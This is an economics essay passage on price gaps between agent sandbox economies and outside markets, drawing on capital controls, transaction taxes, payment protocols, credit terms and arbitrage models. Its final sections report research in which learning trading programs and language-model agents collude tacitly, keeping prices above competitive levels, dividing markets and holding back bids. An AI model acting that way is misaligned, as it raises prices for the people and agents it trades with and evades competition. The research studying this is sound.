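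The right to convert closed the price gap at the Chinese broker Huatai, but in Venezuela it widened one. After the government imposed controls in February 2003, holders of shares in the telephone company CANTV could not convert them into American receipts for several months, and the receipts traded at a discount of less than 10% to the shares. When the Bank of New York announced in May that it would resume conversions, the discount rose to between 30% and 45%. Investors could now use the shares to move money out of the country, which raised the local price.

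Argentina brought controls back in September 2019, and the trade through New York again became a standard way to get dollars. Argentines call the resulting exchange rate the *contado con liquidación*. At times in 2020, 2022 and 2023, a dollar bought this way cost more than twice the official price. The gap shrank after a large devaluation in December 2023 and fell to a few percent after the government lifted most of the limits on individuals in April 2025.

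Even a gap of a few percent attracted arbitrageurs. Individuals could now buy dollars at the official rate, sell them at the higher rate by trading securities, and repeat. In September 2025 the central bank made buyers of official dollars wait 90 days before selling through the securities market, and the gap widened again. These traders had kept the two rates close by selling dollars where they were expensive, and the rule stopped them from doing so.

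### Transaction taxes in Sweden, France and Italy

Some governments tax every share trade, including domestic ones. Sweden began doing so in 1984, at 1% for a purchase and sale together, and doubled the rate in 1986. The tax applied to trades through Swedish brokers, so investors could avoid it by using a broker in London. By 1990 more than half of trading in Swedish shares had moved there. The economist Steven Umlauf found no sign that the tax had reduced volatility. When Sweden extended the tax to bonds in 1989, at far lower rates, bond trading fell by about 85% in the first week as investors turned to untaxed instruments. Sweden abolished the taxes in the early 1990s, and much of the trading came back.

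France avoided Sweden's mistake by taxing purchases of shares in large French companies wherever in the world the trade takes place. The tax began in August 2012 at 0.2%. Most estimates of the lasting fall in trading are between about 10% and 20%, and studies have found little effect on volatility. But the tax applies only to an investor's net purchases over the day, so a bot that buys and sells within the same second pays nothing on the shares, even though Tobin's tax would have fallen most heavily on such short trades.

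Italy followed in March 2013 with a tax of about 0.1% on exchange trades and twice that on off-exchange trades. It also taxes derivatives, which makes them less useful for avoiding the tax. Bid-ask spreads on the taxed shares widened, and volatility did not fall there either.

The French tax did achieve one of Tobin's aims. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that ownership of the taxed shares shifted from short-term to long-term investors. But they found no evidence that the shift improved the market, and concluded that lower trading volume had made the shares harder to trade.

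## Goods and credits that could trade inside and outside agent sandboxes

Anyone charging for trade between an agent sandbox and the outside would have to know which things can carry value across, just as France had to choose which shares to tax. Existing agent markets differ widely in this. At one extreme, agents pay with the same dollars as everyone else. At the other is *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's simulation, where the Mexican restaurants, their customers and the payments are all made up, so an agent's purchases don't affect real prices.

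### Outside money

Money is the easiest thing to move. x402, a payment protocol that began at Coinbase, lets an agent pay for a single web request. The agent requests data, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorization for the payment, usually in USDC. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network's fee. Coinbase does this free for the first 1,000 transactions a month, then charges a tenth of a cent per transaction.

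In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or an average of about 32 cents each. Cards are impractical for payments this small. At the standard online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, cited in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), the fee on a 32-cent payment would be about 31 cents.

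Anyone with a wallet can move USDC into or out of such a market for next to nothing. An agent's coins are interchangeable with a person's, so money inside the market can't trade at a premium to money outside it, and only the cost of moving goods can still keep prices apart. The market is also exposed to drops in the coin's value. If USDC fell to 88 cents again, as it did in March 2023, every price that agents quoted in USDC would be worth 12% less in dollars until they changed the price.

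Charging for these payments at the boundary would be difficult. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that, on the blockchain, an x402 payment looks like any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of signed permission. Ling and colleagues had to identify x402 payments using lists of known facilitators. Counting every transfer of that form would have given a total of 772 million dollars instead of 44 million. A facilitator could charge for payments that leave a sandbox, but agents could then switch to another facilitator, much as Swedish investors used brokers in London.

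For now, very little trade passes through this link. About 21% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop. Another 64% passed between wallets that showed signs of being connected, such as sharing an unusual source of funds. Ling and colleagues traced $187,861 to services they could name, and put the value of independent payments between that amount and $20.3 million. The main catalogue listed 25,163 paid services on Base, but these had only 811 recipients between them, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

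Agents can also spend from a person's card. With Stripe's *Shared payment tokens*, an agent lets a seller charge a stored payment method, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry date. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a version for the Link wallet in which the agent can get a one-time card, but a person has to approve each request. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user sign a mandate that sets a budget in advance, so the agent can buy while the user is away.

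The AP2 documentation includes an example of an agent told to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below 100 dollars. An agent could similarly be told to buy computing below 1.70 dollars an hour, and if it had somewhere to sell the hours, it would be an arbitrageur. A budget limits how much such an agent can trade, as the Korean allowances did. The distinction between cards and stablecoins may also fade, since the Linux Foundation (2026) intends x402 to support both. It has set up a body to run the protocol, with Visa and Mastercard among the 40 members.

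### Prepaid credits

Customers who prepay for an AI model get credits, which are much harder to trade than money. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, credits are non-transferable and normally expire after a year, and the company may close the account of anyone who tries to sell them. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) also forbid sales, restrict credits to the account holder, and make purchased credits expire after a year. Like the one-way game tokens, unused credits normally can't be refunded at either company.

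Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also bans the sale of its promotional credits. It doesn't let customers spend them on certain things, including computing for cryptocurrency mining and upfront payments for Reserved Instances, which customers can resell. Either purchase would let customers turn credits into cash without selling the credits themselves.

OpenAI recently began letting some paying customers buy new credits as a gift, according to its *Gifting credits in ChatGPT*. The purchaser receives a link, which anyone with an eligible account can redeem within 30 days. Customers cannot give away credits they already hold. If nobody redeems the link, the purchaser gets a refund, so a person who bought links to resell would tie up some money but risk little of it. OpenAI says the links cannot be exchanged for money, though it would probably struggle to tell a sale from a gift. The recipient must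 use the same billing currency as the purchaser, which makes it harder to exploit price differences between countries.

Even a large trade in gift links would barely lower the price of credits. The reseller pays OpenAI the full price, so the links can't be much cheaper than credits bought directly. The links would mainly help people who can't buy credits themselves.

### Computing that customers can resell

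A Reserved Instance is a commitment to use a certain type of AWS server for a fixed term at a reduced price. Unlike a prepaid credit, it has an official resale market, and the conditions in AWS's *Sell Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 in the Reserved Instance Marketplace* amount to a detailed description of a wedge:

- AWS keeps 12% of the upfront price that the seller charges.
- The seller must have held the reservation for at least 30 days, and it must have at least a month left to run.
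- An account can sell no more than 50,000 dollars' worth of reservations, or 5,000 of them, in its lifetime.
- Sellers need a bank with a US address.
- Nobody can resell a reservation bought at a volume discount.

Someone who paid $10,000 upfront would have to resell for about $11,364 to break even after the fee. By the end of the 30 days, a one-year reservation has also lost a twelfth of its term. Reselling is useful to a company that reserved too many servers, but it is a poor way for a trader to make money. The rule on volume discounts blocks the most obvious trade, buying in bulk at a discount and reselling to small customers slightly below the ordinary price.

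The fee and the holding period work like the charges on Steam's market for skins. The lifetime limit is stricter than South Korea's annual one because it never resets. These rules cover only the transfer of the reservation, so a customer can still keep the server, run someone else's job on it and charge that person.

### Work and physical goods

The same approach works for credits that can't be sold. An agent can spend them on writing code, cleaning data or running an experiment, and its owner can sell the result for dollars. OpenAI's and Anthropic's credit terms restrict what customers do with the credits, while other agreements govern the sale of finished work. The owner still has to check the work and find a buyer.

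If a dataset takes 5 credits to produce and sells outside for 12 dollars, and checking and selling it cost 4 dollars, each credit has brought in 1.60 dollars. This resembles gold farming, except that gold farmers used cheap labour to earn currency, while the agent's owner spends currency on labour. As with ordinary goods, quality is hard to compare. Two pieces of software differ more than two hours on the same chip, so buyers can't easily tell whether software made inside the sandbox is cheap or just bad.

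Data and code also differ from computing because they stay in the sandbox when someone sells a copy outside. When traders carry computing hours out, fewer hours remain and the inside price rises. If a dataset's owner sells a second copy for 12 dollars at a cost of 1 dollar, the same 5 credits have brought in 19 dollars, or 3.80 each. Selling copies can push down the outside price without making the dataset scarcer inside. It affects the inside price only indirectly, when owners see the profits and compete for the computing needed to produce more data.

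Physical goods can also cross a sandbox's boundary. In Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, agents made 186 deals for items such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. The company adjusted each employee's 100-dollar gift card to reflect what their agent had bought and sold, so a dollar in the market was worth about a dollar outside it. Employees could have resold their purchases online, but half the items cost 12 dollars or less, so reselling those would hardly have been worth the postage.

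Anthropic also ran three extra copies of the market. A broken folding bike, with the same owner and the same buyer, sold for 65 dollars when the company's stronger model was the seller and 38 dollars when a weaker one was. A price gap of about 70% would normally attract traders, but no agent could buy in one market and sell in another, and Anthropic carried out the deals only in the original market.

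### Tokens issued by or about agents

An agent, or a person hoping to profit from its fame, can create a token on a public blockchain. In October 2024 an anonymous person created one for a chatbot called Truth Terminal. The chatbot promoted the token, which was worth hundreds of millions of dollars within weeks.

Anyone with a wallet can trade such a token, usually for a fee of 1% or less. If agents and people trade it on the same blockchain, there is one market and no price gap to close. If a sandbox kept its own version that only registered agents could hold and nobody could convert, the two prices could diverge, as those of A shares and H shares did.

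Because a token of this kind has no outside use, its price is a poor guide to what a credit or an hour of computing is worth. But a speculative boom outside the sandbox can still raise demand for computing inside it. If an agent holds tokens worth 10,000 dollars and outside speculators double the price, the agent can sell them for 20,000 dollars and bid for twice as much computing as before, even though no computing has crossed the boundary.

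### Accounts sold whole

If credits are tied to an account and can't be transferred, a holder can still sell the account. The buyer gets a password or a secret key, and the provider may not see a transfer. The buyer's main risk is losing all the credits, because the provider may close the account or the seller may have kept a copy of the key. If an account holds 1,000 dollars of credits and there is a 20% chance that the provider closes it before the buyer can spend them, a buyer should pay at most 800 dollars.

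Tomašev and colleagues would give agents identities and credentials that could make such accounts more valuable. For example, an agent could hold signed proof of its completed sales or of its right to use a certain amount of computing. Whoever controls the agent's key could present this proof, so a buyer of the key would also get the agent's reputation.

To stop one person from claiming many allowances, Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, for example through an iris scan. That would have stopped the Argentines who opened half a million bank accounts in two days, but it would not stop people from renting out the one account they are entitled to. Foreign traders were asking Koreans to do roughly this when they advertised for partners. Owners can also sell a company along with its accounts without breaking any rule about passwords.

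### A currency made for agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate agent currency that people could buy with ordinary money to give an agent a computing budget. Agents could exchange it back when they needed to act in the outside world. Regulators would keep these exchanges from undermining the sandbox's insulation, perhaps with some human oversight. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss stricter rules for smaller community currencies, which would ban exchange or cap it at a low limit. They say such a currency could also be tied to shared computing.

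The difficulty is that a currency gets an exchange rate from the things it buys. Suppose a credit buys one hour of computing inside, an hour sells for 2.00 dollars outside, and resale costs 10%. Anyone who can resell can turn a credit into 1.80 dollars, so to that person it is worth at least 1.80, even if exchanging credits for dollars is illegal. More generally, the minimum is

P × (1 − c) ÷ q

where P is the outside price of a good in dollars, c is the cost of reselling it as a share of that price, and q is its inside price in credits. If the agents' demand for computing rises and an hour costs 1.25 credits, the minimum falls to 1.44 dollars. With several goods, the best one counts. A dataset that costs 4 credits inside and sells for 9 dollars outside, with resale costs of 15%, would make a credit worth at least 1.91 dollars.

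The price of a credit can also have an upper limit. If people can bring in an hour of computing for 2.20 dollars, including the 10% cost of moving it, and sell it for one credit, the credit can't stay much above 2.20 dollars. The same reasoning gave a shadow exchange rate for the won, with coins instead of hours of computing.

An official exchange rate has to stay within this range, from 1.80 to 2.20 dollars a credit, or traders can make an easy profit. If the operator sells credits for 1.50 dollars, buyers can spend each one on an hour of computing and resell the hour for 1.80 after costs, a profit of 20%. The overseers then have to turn most buyers away, and their approval becomes worth 30 cents a credit to whoever gets it. If the operator instead buys credits for 2.50 dollars, traders will bring in hours for 2.20, sell them for credits and exchange the credits for dollars until the operator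 runs out of dollars or stops paying. When the outside price of computing rises to 3.00 dollars an hour, the range moves to 2.70 to 3.30. Human oversight can slow the exchanges, but it can't hold a rate outside the range unless it also stops people from reselling what they buy with credits.

Dividing the sandbox among several special-purpose currencies, which Tomašev and colleagues favour to contain risks, has the same problem. If an hour costs one climate credit or three health credits, a climate credit is worth about three health credits to anyone who can trade hours for both.

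The 1.80 dollar minimum applies only to people who can resell, and only to as many hours as they can sell. A user without an outside buyer might value a spare credit at nothing. If agents can trade credits with each other, that user can sell to someone who has an outside buyer, and a common price should emerge. If they can't, each holder has their own exchange rate, and the sandbox has no common price.

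This matters for another part of the proposal, in which Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same number of credits so that their agents can bid for shared resources on equal terms. If each user gets 100 credits, those who can resell them have received at least 180 dollars, while the others have received only the right to bid. If credits can change hands, people short of money will be tempted to sell theirs to people with plenty, and the bidding will again reflect outside wealth. It is fair to defend such trading on the grounds that sellers choose to sell and so are better off, but it gives up the equal bargaining power that the credits were meant to provide.

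### What the restrictions cost

An operator can make credits harder to trade outside, but each way of doing so also makes them less useful:

| Restriction | Existing example | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the account holder can spend credits | OpenAI, Anthropic | An agent can't use them to pay another agent |
| Credits expire | OpenAI, Anthropic | Saving for a large job is risky |
| Credits buy only certain services | AWS promotional credits | Holders need ordinary money for the rest |
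| Lifetime limit on resale | AWS Reserved Instances | Large customers are stuck with servers they don't need |
| A person approves each payment | Stripe's Link wallet | The agent has to wait |

Tying credits to a named account is the strongest of these, but it makes a marketplace nearly unworkable. OpenAI's credits work well enough because their holders want to buy from OpenAI, whereas agents in a sandbox are supposed to buy from each other. The operator could allow transfers only between registered agents, but then the insulation depends on none of those agents having an owner who also trades outside.

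Requiring a person to approve each payment would be almost as damaging for x402-sized purchases. If each approval takes ten seconds and the person earns 18 dollars an hour, it costs 5 cents, or 16% of the average x402 payment. Requiring approval only for large transfers would cost much less, but traders could split their transfers to stay below the threshold.

Expiry leaves the market working and stops people from hoarding credits as an investment. But a customer who expects a tenth of their credits to lapse is in effect paying 11% more for the rest. In the OpenAI forum thread *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy*, one user reports losing more than 1,000 dollars' worth. Expiry can also backfire as insulation between the markets, because an owner with no other use for a credit that is about to lapse should accept almost any price for whatever it can still produce. If many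 credits lapse on the same day, owners will rush to sell cheap code and data outside the sandbox just before the deadline. Staggering the expiry dates would spread those sales out.

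## Whether one boundary-crossing agent can link the prices

If only one agent carries computing into a sandbox, it has no reason to close the price gap completely, because it profits from the gap.

### How much a sole arbitrageur ships

Suppose an hour of computing costs 200 cents outside the sandbox and 210 cents inside when nobody moves hours across the boundary. Moving an hour costs 1 cent. Every thousand hours moved in lowers the inside price by 9 cents and raises the outside price by 1 cent, so the gap narrows by 10 cents.

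| Hours shipped | Inside price | Outside price | Gap | Arbitrageur's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 207.30 | 200.30 | 7.0 | $18.00 |
| 450 | 205.95 | 200.45 | 5.5 | $20.25 |
| 600 | 204.60 | 200.60 | 4.0 | $18.00 |
| 900 | 201.90 | 200.90 | 1.0 | 0 |

The arbitrageur makes the most profit by shipping 450 hours and leaving a gap of 5.5 cents. It could ship another hour at a profit, but that would reduce what it earns on the other 450.

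To see what rivals change, write G for the gap without trade and t for the wedge, here in cents. Each unit shipped lowers the inside price by a and raises the outside price by b, and k = a + b. If all arbitrageurs together ship X, the gap is G − kX, and one who ships x of that total earns

x(G − t − kX)

Shipping one more unit brings in G − t − kX but takes k off the profit on each of the x units. The arbitrageur stops when the two are equal, at G − t − kX = kx. With N identical arbitrageurs, each ships

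x = (G − t) ÷ [k(N + 1)]

and the remaining gap is

(G + Nt) ÷ (N + 1)

In Cournot competition, each trader chooses a quantity and takes the others' quantities as given. If G is 10 and t is 1, one arbitrageur leaves a gap of 5.5, two leave 4 and nine leave 1.9. Under perfect competition, the gap falls to 1, which is the wedge t.

N arbitrageurs leave 1/(N + 1) of the part of the price gap that exceeds the wedge. Six equally large ones, about as many as redeemed Tether in an average month, would leave a seventh. Fewer arbitrageurs close less of this excess, but the no-trade band doesn't widen, because even a sole arbitrageur starts trading as soon as the gap exceeds the wedge.

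### Pass-through inward and outward

Now suppose the agents want more computing, enough to raise the inside price by another cent if nobody traded. G rises by a cent, the arbitrageurs ship more hours in, and the outside price rises by

(b ÷ k) × N ÷ (N + 1)

If the one-cent shock starts outside instead, they ship fewer hours in, and the inside price rises by

(a ÷ k) × N ÷ (N + 1)

When a is 9 and b is 1, one arbitrageur passes 5% of an inside shock to the outside market and 45% of an outside shock to the inside market. Both formulas apply only outside the no-trade band.

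These percentages divide the price change in one market by the change that would have occurred in the other without trade. Pass-through calculated from the actual prices alone is slightly different. After a one-cent outside shock, the outside price rises by 0.95 cents and the inside price by 0.45 cents, so the measured pass-through is 47% rather than 45%.

A market with twice as many similar buyers and sellers moves half as much when someone ships in a given quantity. If the two markets differ only in size, b ÷ k is therefore the sandbox's share of their combined size, which is 10% in the example. Other shares give these results:

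| Sandbox's share of both markets | One arbitrageur | Nine arbitrageurs | Perfect competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% out, 50% in | 0.09% out, 90% in | 0.1% out, 99.9% in |
| 10% | 5% out, 45% in | 9% out, 81% in | 10% out, 90% in |
| 50% | 25% out, 25% in | 45% out, 45% in | 50% out, 50% in |

Outside prices mostly determine prices in a small sandbox. Shocks inside a sandbox noticeably move outside prices only if the sandbox is large relative to the outside market for that good, or if the shock is very large. The market for one good may be much smaller than the outside economy, so a sandbox that buys a negligible share of the world's computing could still be half the market for one kind of medical dataset. If the inside price would have doubled from 200 to 400 cents without trade, a sole arbitrageur in a sandbox with a 10% share would raise the outside price by about 10 cents,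 or 5%.

Pass-through also helps distinguish a lack of competition from a high wedge. A steady gap of 5.5 cents could come from one arbitrageur with a wedge of 1 cent, or from many with a wedge of 5.5 cents. But if the gap that would exist without trade grows by a cent, the sole arbitrageur lets the actual gap grow by half a cent, while competing arbitrageurs keep it at 5.5 cents.

### Entry costs, thin markets and time

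This linear model resembles several published models but is simpler. Their arbitrageurs also know that their trades move prices. Zigrand's *A general equilibrium analysis of strategic arbitrage* (2004) lets the number of arbitrageurs depend on the cost of entry. Zigrand's earlier working paper, *Arbitrage and Endogenous Market Integration* (1999), assumes that arbitrageurs pay a fixed cost to enter and can then trade between markets at no further cost. As the entry cost falls, more arbitrageurs enter and prices usually converge, but gaps last longer in shallow markets, where small trades move prices a lot. Zigrand also constructs economies that stay separated no matter how many arbitrageurs enter.

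The linear model can also include entry. Each arbitrageur's profit is (G − t)² ÷ [k(N + 1)²]. If being ready to trade for the period costs $2, five arbitrageurs can cover that cost in the computing example, leaving a gap of 2.5 cents. If the market were thinner and each thousand hours traded narrowed the gap by 20 cents instead of 10, only three could cover it, and the gap would be 3.25 cents.

Rahi and Zigrand (2007), in *Strategic Financial Innovation in Segmented Markets*, take the number of arbitrageurs as given and derive the linear price response from investors' preferences. The response is smaller where more investors trade. Their arbitrageurs pay no wedge and start with no money, but must be fully covered against every possible outcome. The paper's main question is which securities such traders would create. *Walrasian foundations for equilibria in segmented markets* (2013), also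 by Rahi and Zigrand, shows that an economy with segmented markets and strategic arbitrageurs converges to a suitably defined competitive economy with no arbitrageurs.

The most important difference appears in *Gradual Arbitrage* (Oehmke, 2009), where trading takes time and trading faster temporarily moves prices more. A sole arbitrageur spreads its trades evenly over time to avoid this cost. In the paper's numerical example, half the original gap remains at the midpoint and a twelfth at the end. With ten arbitrageurs, each hurrying to trade before the others, the gap falls immediately to about 18% of the original and is below 1% by the midpoint.

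Oehmke's sole arbitrageur leaves only a twelfth of the gap, while the one in the linear model leaves half of the excess over the wedge. The results differ because Oehmke's arbitrageur responds to a single shock by trading an asset that people keep. It sells the first units while the gap is wide and the rest as the gap narrows, and the later sales don't reduce what it has already earned. In the linear model, every hour shipped in a period sells at the same price, and the agents need new hours in the next period. The linear model therefore suits computing, which nobody can store, and Oehmke's suits a token or credit that holders can save. One patient arbitrageur might eventually bring the prices of a credit close together but leave a lasting gap in the price of computing.

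### When one arbitrageur is enough

A sole arbitrageur may have to behave competitively if others could easily replace it. Suppose a rival with a wedge of 3 cents is ready to ship hours as soon as that is profitable. The incumbent, whose wedge is 1 cent, does best to keep the gap just under 3 cents instead of at 5.5. But the threat works only if the rival expects to earn something before the incumbent reacts. An incumbent that can increase its shipments within milliseconds may deter any rival that has to pay to enter, and so keep the 5.5-cent gap. An operator that licenses only one agent to cross the boundary removes the threat.

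If arbitrageurs compete on price, two can be enough to link the prices. Suppose each offers to sell imported hours at a stated markup and can supply everyone who wants them. Whoever charges less gets all the business, so they undercut each other until the markup is 1 cent. If they chose quantities instead, the gap would be 4 cents. If they compete on price but neither has enough money to supply the whole market, each gains less by undercutting, and the gap moves back towards 4 cents.

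One agent is also enough if its owner doesn't want to maximise profit. A sandbox operator could instruct its own agent to import any quantity at the outside price plus 1 cent. The agent would make no profit, and the gap could not exceed 1 cent as long as the agent could pay for the hours.

Capital can matter more than the number of arbitrageurs. With $400, a sole arbitrageur can buy about 200 hours at a time, which leaves a price gap of about 8 cents. Once it has spent the money, further shocks don't pass between the markets, as under a quantity cap. Nine arbitrageurs with enough money for 50 hours each ship 450 hours in total and leave a gap of 5.5 cents, the same gap that one arbitrageur with plenty of money leaves.

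More capital does not always help, however. Fardeau (2020) finds that when arbitrageurs have market power, losing capital doesn't always make markets less liquid, and financial limits on them can sometimes leave everyone better off. Makarov (2020) studies an arbitrageur in an illiquid market that cares about interim results as well as final profit. The arbitrageur can survive a bad period by buying more of what it already holds to support the price. This can also trap it in a huge position and keep the price wrong for a long time, even if other arbitrageurs are present.

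### Counting copies of one agent

A register of agents may overstate the number of competitors. If one owner runs nine copies of an agent and wants the highest total profit, each copy should ship 50 hours. The gap is then 5.5 cents, although nine accounts are trading.

If nine separate owners run the copies, each for its own profit, the formula gives 1.9 cents, assuming each copy treats the other eight shipments as fixed. A copy might instead reason that the other eight, being identical programs with the same information, will choose whatever it chooses. If it ships x, all nine ship x, so the best choice is again 50 hours. The copies can therefore act as one arbitrageur without communicating, even though they have different owners.

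Copies may also make the same mistakes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can work well with individually naive traders if their errors are independent, but agents running the same underlying model may share errors. Suppose each of nine agents typically misjudges its shipment of 90 hours by 10%. Independent errors would typically shift the total by 27 hours and the gap by about 0.3 cents. A shared error would shift the total by 81 hours and the gap by 0.8 cents, a large change in a gap of 1.9 cents.

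### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Agents with different owners might also learn to avoid competing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated trading programs that were given an asset's value and repeatedly chose how much of the asset to buy or sell. Each program used Q-learning, which means it tried actions, kept a running score for each action in each situation, and increasingly picked the one with the highest score.

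The traders operate in one market and profit from private information, so this is not a test of arbitrage between two markets, but they have the same incentive to hold back as arbitrageurs do. With I traders, the denominator of each trader's order size is I + 1 if they compete and 2I if they form a cartel. The linear model likewise has N + 1 for rivals and would have 2N for a cartel.

When there was little random trading by others, two programs earned about 75% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. In the computing example, that corresponds to a gap of 4.75 cents, halfway between the 4 cents that two rivals leave and the 5.5 cents that a cartel leaves. The programs had learned to trade cautiously and to respond to a large price movement with a short burst of aggressive trading, which punished anyone who caused it. When Dou and colleagues stopped giving the programs past prices,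 the extra profit disappeared. The extra profit also shrank as the number of traders rose beyond a few.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously for a different reason. If an aggressive trade coincided with bad luck, the program gave that trade a very low score and stopped trying it, so it never learned that the trade was usually profitable. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". An arbitrage agent could learn to ship too little in the same way if prices sometimes moved against it while it was crossing the boundary.

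Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues themselves say the programs had no agreement, communication or intent. That may matter a great deal in court, but it doesn't affect the price gap.

A better reason for doubt is that the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds of trading before their strategies settled. At one round a second, 20 million rounds would take about 230 days. The programs also all used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't essential to it.

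More recent algorithms learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms that used programs to set prices. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about 14 hours at one round a second. In 36% of simulations, the punishment for a one-round price cut was strong enough to make the cut unprofitable.

### Language-model agents and price wars

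Agents built on language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two of them set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices, but they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

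Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had large effects on prices. Agents told more than once not to undermine profitability charged more than agents told that a lower price usually sells more units. To test why, Fish and colleagues stopped the simulation, replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and restarted the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

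The original experiments used GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Prices averaged 1.79, which is 71% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. If two arbitrage agents set their markups the same way, they would leave a gap of about 4.2 cents in the computing example, instead of 1 cent. This estimate is rough because the firms in the experiment sold slightly different products. Hours of computing are more alike, so undercutting a rival would win more business.

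Owners have a reason to make their agents more competitive. When the two GPT-4 agents had different instructions, the one told about the benefits of low prices earned more. But when both had that instruction, prices still averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

An arbitrageur also has to buy what it ships, and agents can hold back when buying too. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have left them almost no profit. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often made an average profit of 0.6% of the item's value, compared with 11.5% for agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments.

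Agents that can carry several goods have another way to avoid competing. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents choosing quantities of several products divided the market between them. If two arbitrage agents did this, one might carry only computing and the other only data. Each good would then have one arbitrageur, and the price gap for computing would be 5.5 cents instead of 4.

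If nine rivals colluded perfectly, they would widen the gap from 1.9 to 5.5 cents. The share of an inside shock that reached the outside market would fall from 9% to 5%, and the share of an outside shock that reached the sandbox would fall from 81% to 45%. Collusion would thus insulate the two markets from each other, but the agents inside would pay about 3 cents more for each hour. It would also add a new source of instability, because a price war among the arbitrageurs would suddenly lower the inside price by at least those 3 cents, even if supply and demand had not changed in either market.
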